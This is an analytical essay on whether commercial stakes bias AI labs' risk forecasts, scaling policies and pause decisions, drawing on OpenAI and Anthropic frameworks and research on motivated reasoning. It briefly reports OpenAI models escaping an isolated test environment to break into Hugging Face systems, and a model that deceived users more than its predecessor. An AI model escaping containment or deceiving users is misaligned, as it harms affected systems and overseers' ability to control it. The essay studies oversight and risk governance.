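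Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned the week GPT-4o launched. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His criticism covered several years and did not mention the GPT-4o tests, so it supports the general claim that OpenAI put products ahead of safety more than the specific allegation about those tests.

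In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, when they had previously had months. Some testers had less than a week with o3 before its expected launch. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

Both sides may be right. Automation can do weeks of work in a day, and a short test can be good enough if a model is far below a threshold. But some dangerous abilities appear only after testers learn to use a model well, and automation does not replace that experience. The more serious problem with GPT-4o is the order of events. If leaders have already set the release date and planned the party, a tester who finds something worrying on the fifth day has to persuade them to cancel both. The test results can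 still be accurate, but the company has made a worrying result much harder to act on than a reassuring one.

Labs sometimes postpone a planned release to run more tests. In July 2025 OpenAI was about to release a model whose weights anyone could download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the chief executive's explanation that the company needed time for more safety tests, because weights "can't be pulled back" once they are public. OpenAI released the model the following month. A worse test result might have changed the decision to release, but the only visible effect of the additional tests was a delay of a few weeks.

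Of the 2026 cases, GPT-6.1 Astra's began most like GPT-4o's, because OpenAI had again planned a launch before it finished judging the model's safety. OpenAI kept to the planned date for GPT-4o in 2024 but gave up the Astra launch in 2026. The cases are too different to show that OpenAI's procedures had improved, since staff in 2024 did not report finding a problem as serious as the one Jain described. But the Astra case does show that commercial plans did not always decide the outcome.

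### Could public restraint be marketing?

A lab that calls its own model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how powerful the model is. OpenAI's behaviour around Astra gives this objection some support. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) notes that, only days before the warning, the company had announced that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI launched the model four weeks later with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most kinds of work.

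If labs gain from alarming announcements, those announcements become weaker evidence of danger. Suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a lab with an interest in releasing its models warns about 20% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous after a warning is about 53%. Now suppose that the lab also issues a warning, purely for publicity, about one in ten of the models it would otherwise have cleared. It then warns about 28% of the dangerous models and 11.8% of the safe ones:

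(0.10 × 0.28) ÷ (0.10 × 0.28 + 0.90 × 0.118) = 0.028 ÷ 0.134, or about 21%

The warning is still informative, because it doubles the original 10%, but it is worth much less than before.

What a company gives up to act on a warning helps show whether the warning is real or just publicity. OpenAI could have announced that Astra was dangerous without pausing anything. Instead, it said that the new security measures had caused great cost and delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These claims come from the company itself, but a publicity campaign would not have required such sacrifices.

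The marketing explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI told the public that its new model deceived users more than the old one, which is bad publicity. It also gave up the launch a day before its annual developer conference, as AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) points out, when a new model would have been especially useful. But the cancellation may also have benefited OpenAI. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while the industry was under pressure to show that it could control its products, and OpenAI said it expected its future models to be even more capable.

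A company can also make a decision for safety reasons and then advertise it. OpenAI may have announced the Astra warning so quickly for publicity, but that does not explain why it held back its largest training run for weeks. What a company stopped doing is better evidence of whether a forecast influenced its decision than what it announced.

### What companies have not published

The public record is probably biased towards warnings made before the release decision. A company that expects trouble has reasons to announce it early, so that regulators and customers are not surprised. A company that expects no trouble usually says so on launch day, in the document that announces the release. Two examples are the July judgment that GPT-5.6 was below the top cyber level and Anthropic's February conclusion that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Staff may have reached such judgments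 weeks before the launch or the night before, and the documents would not show which.

Some decisions to hold back a model never become public. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model that it had not publicly named. Labs may have quietly abandoned other models because of an internal forecast, so the public record may understate how often forecasts restrain them. It may instead overstate this if labs have also released models despite undisclosed internal warnings.

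Three internal records would settle most of these questions: the first written launch date, the first risk estimate, and the drafts between that estimate and the published one. Journalists obtained some of this information about GPT-4o from employees. For Astra, OpenAI published the date of its first alarming conclusion but not the launch date it planned at the time. If OpenAI planned on 6 August to release Astra in mid-August, the warning delayed the release by about three weeks. If it planned to release Astra in early September, it strengthened the safeguards and kept to its schedule.

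## Can "others will build it anyway" justify going ahead?

A lab that admits its own model is dangerous can still argue for going ahead by predicting that rivals will build something equally dangerous whatever it does. This forecast can support continued scaling at almost any level of absolute risk, because the lab compares going ahead with letting less careful companies take the lead. The argument holds only if rivals would not slow down in response to a pause and the result would be worse without the lab at the frontier.

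### The argument from accumulated computing power

OpenAI made an early version of the argument in February 2023, in Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman considered whether AGI would arrive soon or late, and whether the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful successors would be slow or fast. He thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, which would leave more time to learn from each system. He argued that an early start would help because labs could coordinate more easily and there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning existing computing power that nobody has yet used to train a more capable model.

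Suppose the available computing power triples every year and all labs stop training larger models for two years. The next model could use nine times as much computing power as the last. If the labs had kept going, they would have had a year to study an intermediate-sized model before reaching that point. A lab could still train the intermediate model first after a pause, but it might not if it expected rivals to skip that step. So this argument also depends on a forecast about competitors.

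It also assumes that the supply of chips grows at the same rate during a pause. If investors pay for chips because AI keeps improving, a pause would slow the growth in supply too. If supply grew 1.5-fold a year, the jump after two years would be 2.25-fold. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* objects that Altman was trying to expand the same supply he had given as a reason to hurry. Its author later commented on a copy of the essay that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

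In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's plan to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The argument supports building now and being careful later, so its value depends on whether the company does become careful.

### From what rivals have done to what they might do

The conditions for using the "others will build it anyway" argument have loosened since 2023. When METR first proposed responsible scaling policies, it suggested an escape clause, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. OpenAI adopted a narrower clause in 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in 2026, partly because of what rivals might do.

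| Text | What must be true of rivals | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Their continued scaling is unacceptably risky, and the company has exhausted other ways to prevent it | Tell employees, the board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
| OpenAI's clause, 2025 | One has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
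| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | They seem likely enough to continue without strong safeguards | Explain its reasoning in a risk report if it finds the absolute risk high |

OpenAI also has to judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Without this condition, if OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50% (both figures are invented), OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 51% and still be more protective than the rival.

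Rivals' behaviour can also influence OpenAI's decisions through a second provision that has fewer conditions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not promise to announce when this has affected a decision. Both provisions may change, because OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

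### Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the marginal risk from its own systems and the absolute risk, which it defined as the danger the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like its own. It judged the risks low and concluded that the benefits of its work outweighed them, so it did not need to argue that rivals would be just as dangerous without Anthropic.

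The current policy also covers the case in which Anthropic finds that the absolute risk is high but wants to continue, partly because its marginal risk is lower. Anthropic must then publish four additional pieces of analysis:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits would come from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

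If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, instead of only hearing about it afterwards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when it thinks its own contribution is small.

These rules make it harder for Anthropic to rely on the "others will build it anyway" argument without saying so. But they do not require it to estimate how likely rivals would be to slow down if Anthropic did. Its definition of marginal risk refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which assumes that rivals would not slow down.

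Marginal reasoning also works better for some dangers than for others. A criminal who can already get help from a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one. But suppose five labs each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe. The total chance is about 4.9%, or 3.9% if one lab stops. That lab adds almost a full percentage point of risk however reckless the other four are, unless its absence makes them more dangerous.

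### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", and it ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

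If clear evidence means 90% confidence, Anthropic would have no duty to delay when it was only 70% sure that no rival was close, even though it would probably be in the lead. Uncertainty about rivals now favours going ahead, whereas under the 2024 rules Anthropic held back when it was unsure about its own model.

Anthropic also promises to delay if it needs time to match competitors' safety measures. This promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained, so one competitor that can't is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were four such competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make that case, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could.

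Anthropic's remaining commitment is to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it does not have to delay anything to do this.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Karnofsky describes the commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as a signal of intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem. He opposes a stricter rule that would make Anthropic pause unless it had evidence that competitors were taking certain precautions. Such a rule, he argues, could force a very damaging pause that nobody thought would help. His concern is reasonable because labs can hide their strongest models, but that secrecy is also a reason to doubt any confident forecast of what rivals are about to do.

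### A model of the decision

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 4% if the lab proceeds, 5% if it pauses and its rivals do not slow down, and 1% if it pauses and they do. If p is the chance that rivals slow down in response:

risk if the lab pauses = (p × 1%) + ((1 − p) × 5%) = 5% − (p × 4%)

Pausing is better when this is below 4%, which happens when p is greater than 25%.

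| Chance that rivals slow down | Risk if the lab pauses | Risk if it proceeds | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6% | 4% | Proceed |
| 25% | 4.0% | 4% | Equal |
| 40% | 3.4% | 4% | Pause |
| 60% | 2.6% | 4% | Pause |

A lab will proceed if it puts the chance at 20% and pause if it puts it at 30%. No outsider could show which estimate is right, and the lab would profit from the lower one. Small errors near 25% do little harm. But if the lab estimates 10% and the true chance is 60%, proceeding adds 1.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

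The 5% risk from pausing alone is also the lab's own estimate, based on how much worse it thinks things would be if it fell behind. If that risk were 4.2%, the lab should pause whenever the chance that rivals follow exceeds about 6%, but if it were 7%, that chance would have to exceed 50%. Several labs may each believe that they are the careful one whose lead protects everybody, though at most one of them can be right.

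A lab can also change p by talking about it. Suppose rivals would have a 35% chance of slowing down if the lab paused, so a pause would reduce the risk to 3.6%. The lab then announces that nobody would follow a pause and that it will keep pace with the fastest competitor. In response, rivals plan for a race and investors fund it, which makes the lab's forecast more accurate. The chance that rivals would slow down falls to 15%, and a pause would now raise the risk to 4.4%.

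The lab could instead offer to slow down on the condition that the others do too. If they refuse, it proceeds and the risk stays at 4%, so in this model the offer is never worse than proceeding without one. With a 25% chance of acceptance, the expected risk is 3.25%. However, rivals may be less likely to believe an offer than an actual pause, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. A lab could also pause for a month and resume if nobody followed, which would test the forecast with much less delay than a long pause.

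In a June 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Jeremy Howard suggested another option for labs that want to slow AI self-improvement. The lab with the best model would not use it for frontier AI research but would give everyone else access. This would reduce the leader's advantage, but rivals could still use the model to build a better one.

### The case for going ahead

Karnofsky would not want Anthropic to build high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, and he thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances. But he objects to promising to pause alone in advance, because the right choice depends on the political situation and on what evidence the company can show others.

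He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If so, p is close to zero for those companies, and a careful lab that stops gives up its influence for nothing.

A pause might still help by alarming governments, but Karnofsky doubts this too. A lab may become unable to show that its models are safe long before it can convince others that they are dangerous. He expects that a lab that stopped then would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leading lab is the most credible one to propose a joint slowdown, so a lab may do more to bring one about by staying ahead.

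The argument that others will build it anyway is serious, but its strength depends partly on how long a lab would have to pause. A careful lab could become irrelevant if it stopped for years, but probably not if it stopped for six weeks. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's security requirements might have meant stopping for years.

Karnofsky has a financial interest in the answer. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His reasoning could still be right, but readers can't check his judgment of how rivals would react, and he does not name the companies he has in mind.

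### The case against

Critics' best reply is that a lab's rivals are watching it. When a leading company known for caution says that pausing alone is futile, every other company gains a respectable reason to continue, and each can point to the others as proof. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes one commitment that Anthropic abandoned as a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A rival that had been considering such a promise now has less reason to make it. Karnofsky answers that no company would have kept the promise anyway, which is also a forecast about what companies will do.

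What leading labs tell the public also affects political interest in strict regulation. Karnofsky, however, treats the lack of that interest as part of the situation Anthropic faces.

The companies also state the forecast too vaguely to test. Altman wrote in 2023 that short timelines "seem more amenable to coordination". Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a situation where pausing alone does harm "looks likely enough" to prepare for. Neither gave a probability, although in the model above the difference between 10% and 40% can reverse the decision.

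Even a precise forecast would be hard to check if the lab acted on it. If a lab proceeds because it expects rivals to ignore a pause, nobody finds out how they would have reacted to one. The rivals' continued progress seems to confirm the forecast, but they may be continuing because the lab did. Only a lab that slows down produces evidence of how rivals respond.

### Did rivals follow, slow down or coordinate?

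Rivals have copied inexpensive safety measures. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first safety policy in 2023, and that some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with stronger biological safeguards within two months of each other. This is evidence that competition does not always lower standards, but none of these measures required a company to stop training.

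In June 2026 Anthropic called for labs to have the option of a joint slowdown. Under the conditions quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), several leading labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Goldstein considers China the largest obstacle and notes that Anthropic's report never mentions it. Fortune (2026) and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) both note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. A company gives up little by calling for a pause that depends on everyone else until the others agree.

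OpenAI slowed down in August without an agreement, which is a better test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models had escaped their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

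Six months earlier, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. OpenAI's pause is at least a partial counterexample, because some of it followed from a threshold in the company's own framework. Karnofsky could fairly reply that a few weeks is not a significant slowdown.

OpenAI does not seem to have lost its position by pausing, since it released Astra in early September. But the pause did not quickly lead to a joint slowdown. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company as looking for help in slowing the competition. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs, but that agreement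 might be difficult. Altman had expected in 2023 that an early start would make coordination easier, but this had not yet happened.

By then Altman was also defining the goal more modestly. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he supported shared standards and independent auditors but said that pacing AI development did not mean stopping it. On 30 November OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. It wrote that its own pause had hurt it competitively and that a lab holding back alone could fall behind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company did not specify where the first limit would be or how a lab would pass the check.

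By then, Anthropic had announced its own training delay, from November to January. Two of the leading labs had slowed some work within four months, which is some evidence against the forecast that no lab will hold back. But they did so at different times and without shared rules, and Anthropic may not have been responding to OpenAI. To find out whether one lab's pause leads others to slow down, researchers would need to know when each company had planned to start its next large training run and when it actually did.

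## What does research show about forecasters with a stake in the answer?

People who know which answer would help their side tend to predict that answer, even in private and even when they are paid to be accurate. Experiments with students, auditors and forensic psychologists have found this repeatedly, although the size of the effect varies and some attempts to produce it have failed. Some forecasts for public works, government budgets and the space shuttle had larger errors in the same direction, but it is harder to tell whether those forecasters lied, fooled themselves, or made honest estimates from which someone chose the most favorable. None of these studies tested AI developers, so applying them to AI labs is an inference.

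### Learning a role before or after the evidence

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested the effect of order directly in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, then privately guessed how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. A student earned a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the award, which was $30,560 (Landeo, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, 2014). The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and delay cost them both legal fees.

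Some students learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. When students knew their side first, those playing the motorcyclist expected a larger award than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when students learned their side afterwards. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the experiment was designed this way because it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it.

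A lab's risk estimate can therefore be biased even when staff write it months before the release decision, if they already know their employer wants to release the model.

The bias also appears quickly. Spamann (2024) found it in law students who had spent 40 minutes or less on a case as advocates, and a simple intervention did not remove it.

Bias from an assigned role can persist after the role ends. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) asked 149 students to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case and sketch a pleading. The students then stopped acting for their side and predicted how a real court would decide, with €5 for a correct answer. Of the former prosecutors, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the former defenders. In a second experiment, 92 students had a one-in-ten chance of receiving €100 for a correct answer, and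 the gap was 16 percentage points. Both results are statistically weak. The first was significant only on a one-sided test, and the second narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test.

The students on the two sides looked up much the same evidence, but each side came to discount the facts that hurt its case. A lab's forecast could therefore be biased even if the lab could show that its staff had read every test result. In both experiments, the students who took longer to make their predictions showed no clear bias, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

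### Professional judgement on identical cases

Students might be easier to sway than professionals. For their 2013 paper *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sexual offenders' risk. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes how the researchers made the job look real. They offered the experts a two-day training workshop in exchange for paid consulting work, supposedly for a state agency. Weeks later the experts met an actual attorney and all scored the same four files, some believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

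Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, though not every expert showed this bias. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the same offender as riskier than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of the 50% expected without bias.

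Auditors showed a smaller effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29% of its accounts, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. The effect might be stronger in practice, because these auditors had no real client to please.

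Other researchers have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of an alleged victim's statement in a child abuse case. Participants working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the statement than those working for the accuser's side did, but the two groups' overall credibility ratings did not differ significantly. They also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from the opposing sides produced no bias.

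In real cases, some of the difference between opposing experts comes from who agrees to work for each side. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) cites research on court cases in which the state's experts reported much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's. Those experts may have held different views before anyone hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. About 9% would work only for the defence, and they tended to oppose the death penalty most strongly. None would work only for the prosecution, and 20% would work for neither side. An employer can therefore end up with sympathetic experts without influencing anyone's judgement.

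### Do forecasters believe their own numbers?

Moore and colleagues tested whether experts who shade a report to please a client still know the truth. They put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them, to negotiate the sale of a company. The agents first gave public advice, then wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors.

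The private valuations were still far apart. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents estimated that their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13 million, but it was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a further experiment with another 112 people, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

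Agents who received a flat fee were also biased, and the payment method made no significant difference. The experiment had only 56 agents across six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment. Still, it suggests that lab employees without shares in the company could be biased in its favour.

The bias seems to come partly from what people focus on. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students and asked some of them to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. If the students had been bluffing, making the list probably would not have changed their private predictions much.

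### Construction costs, budgets and shuttle failures

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Nine out of ten projects went over their estimates. Actual costs were 28% higher than estimated on average, and 45% higher for rail. In a 2005 study of demand, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that rail lines attracted about half as many passengers as forecast on average. But road traffic was slightly higher than forecast, so promoters of public works do not always exaggerate demand.

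Flyvbjerg's team argued in 2002 that lying best explained the cost errors. They reasoned that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, but the underestimates had not shrunk in 70 years. Sincere bias can also persist despite experience, which weakens this argument.

In *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui challenged both the data and the accusation of lying. One of their objections was about the starting point for measuring overruns. In an invented example, a government approves a railway at $100 million, adds a station, signs a contract for $125 million and pays $130 million. The overrun is 30% measured from the approval and 4% measured from the contract.

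Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know About Cost Overrun* (2018) that researchers should measure overruns from the decision to build, and accused their critics of mixing starting points and using poor data. They now named behavioural bias as the root cause of overruns. The decision to build is the right starting point for judging whether a forecast misled the people who relied on it. But the critics' objection to blaming planners is reasonable, because a planner who leaves out a station that nobody has yet requested has not lied.

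Jeffrey Frankel found a similar pattern in government budgets. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), he compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. Governments overestimated their budget balance by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

Frankel and Jesse Schreger then looked at the euro area, where governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), they found that governments already above the limit were especially optimistic and wrongly predicted rapid improvement. Of the field examples, this is the closest to a capability threshold, because the forecaster was subject to a rule that gave it a reason to avoid one answer. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic under its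 old policy.

The physicist Richard Feynman described an even larger gap in his appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster. Estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 274 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 missions.

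The managers and engineers worked on the same programme, so the organisation's interests alone can't explain why they disagreed. The engineers dealt more directly with the faults, while the managers had to defend the launch schedule and the budget.

Feynman also described how NASA came to accept a warning sign. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals that were not supposed to erode at all. On one flight it burned a third of the way through a seal, and officials called this a "safety factor of three", treating a design failure as a measure of the safety margin. A lab would make the same mistake if its model crossed a threshold without causing harm and the lab took this as proof that the threshold was too strict.

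### Lying, sincere bias and lucky estimates

A forecast that favours the forecaster's employer can be a deliberate misstatement or the result of sincere motivated reasoning. It can also come from selection. When a decision-maker compares several honest estimates and acts on the most attractive one, that estimate is likely to be too favourable. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper of that name.

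Suppose a lab has three versions of a model, and each really misbehaves in 10 out of every 1,000 tasks. Its test is unbiased but imprecise, and reports either 6 or 14 with equal probability. The lab releases the version with the lowest score. There is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one version scores 6, so the average score of the released version is:

(7/8 × 6) + (1/8 × 14) = 7

The released version looks 30% safer than it is, although nobody has cheated and the test is right on average. With ten versions instead of three, the released version would score almost 6 on average. The rejected versions in the three-version example score 11.5 on average, so they look more dangerous than they are.

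Selection could also explain some of Flyvbjerg's results. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls – Deception or Selection?* (2013) that overruns can appear even if every original estimate is unbiased, because governments are more likely to build the projects that look cheap. A study of completed projects leaves out the rejected ones, whose costs were more likely to have been overestimated.

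| What an investigator could check | Deliberate misstatement | Motivated reasoning | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' private estimates | Less favourable than the published ones | Favourable too | Unbiased across all the options |
| Paying for accuracy in private | Brings out the true estimate | Leaves much of the bias | Does not remove the error |
| Estimates for rejected options | Also favourable, if someone was promoting them | Also favourable, if someone was promoting them | Too unfavourable on average |
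| Number of options compared | Need not matter | Need not matter | More options, larger error |

By these checks, the company-sale experiments point to sincere bias, because the private valuations were skewed in the same direction as the public ones. Selection can't explain Murrie's results either, because his team randomly assigned the experts to a side and did not choose among their scores.

In the field cases, it is harder to tell sincere error from deliberate misstatement. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figures. Either they wanted to reassure the government and keep their funding, or they sincerely believed the figures and had barely communicated with their engineers. For public transport forecasts, there is some direct evidence of deliberate misstatement. The planning scholar Martin Wachs reported in 1990 that planners and consultants had told him of pressure to revise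 their forecasts until the numbers supported a project.

These three effects can also combine. If five teams at a lab each produce a slightly optimistic risk estimate, a manager chooses the lowest, and the press office removes the caveats, the published risk could be far too low even though no single step was outrageous, and an investigator who looked only for lies would miss most of the problem.

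### Do these findings apply to AI labs?

Labs' forecasts involve the kind of judgement that is most open to bias. In Thompson and Loewenstein's negotiation experiments (*Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, 1992), people's ideas of a fair outcome became more self-serving when they had more background information about the dispute. Otzipka and Volbert note that the difference between Murrie's experts was clearer on a checklist that leaves more room for judgement than on a more standardised one. Lab staff have little to interpret in a fixed test score, but much more in a question such as whether AI has "dramatically" accelerated research. As models become too capable for the tests to measure, labs depend more on such questions.

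Labs also choose what to compare their models with, including which benchmarks go into an index and which past period counts as normal progress. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable, and each side tended to name districts that supported its own position. Autor cautions that the negotiators' answers may have been strategic, and the same doubt would apply to a lab's published comparisons.

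Experience is unlikely to correct this bias quickly. Babcock and colleagues argue that litigants would need to lose many times before they blamed their own judgement instead of unfair judges. Labs can improve at forecasting capabilities because they learn within months whether a model reached a predicted test score. They get much less feedback on their forecasts of catastrophic risk, since a year without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk was low.

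Many lab employees fear the technology they are building, which is an important difference from the experiments. A student who plays the defendant and underestimates the award can lose only a few dollars, from a missed bonus and the cost of failing to settle, while a researcher who underestimates a model's danger could be one of its victims. But NASA's managers can't have wanted to lose a crew, and fear of disaster did not make them realistic. Fear may help more when the people who feel it also see the faults and have a say in the decision.

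Safety staff may be biased in the other direction. Their job is to find dangers, just as a prosecutor's job is to find guilt. They might therefore give an ambiguous test result too much weight, while a product team could give it too little. The research predicts that people will lean towards their own side, but employees of one lab may be on different sides. For a release decision, the most important biases are those of the people who can overrule everyone else.

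Who chooses to work at a lab could also shift its forecasts in either direction. Some people who are very worried about AI refuse to work at a lab, as some psychologists refuse death penalty cases. Others join because they are worried and hope to make the work safer. If the most worried employees later resign, the average staff forecast will become more reassuring even though nobody has changed their mind.

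Enthusiasm for AI can produce errors that work against a lab's interest in staying below a threshold. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, using AI tools on some of them. They thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but if lab staff overestimate AI's help in the same way, a survey of their productivity would make the company look closer to the threshold for automated research than it is.

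The size of the bias at a lab is even less certain than its direction. The Bayes illustration earlier assumed that an interested assessor would clear 80% of dangerous models, compared with 10% for an independent one. The auditors differed by only eight percentage points. If an interested assessor cleared eight points more of both dangerous and safe models than the independent one, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous would be:

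(0.10 × 0.18) ÷ (0.10 × 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.90 = 2%

That is worse than the independent assessor's 1.2% but far better than the 8.3% in the original example. However, the auditors imagined a client only briefly, while lab employees may spend years working for a company they want to succeed.

Even a moderate bias can decide a close case. Suppose the two sides in Murrie's experiment differ by 0.85 standard deviations, and a neutral assessor's judgement falls halfway between them. A neutral assessor would then pass a model exactly at the danger line 50% of the time, and an assessor on the company's side would pass it about 66% of the time. For a model two standard deviations over the line, the figures would be about 2% and 6%. A stake in the answer therefore matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when labs have said they could not rule out a danger.

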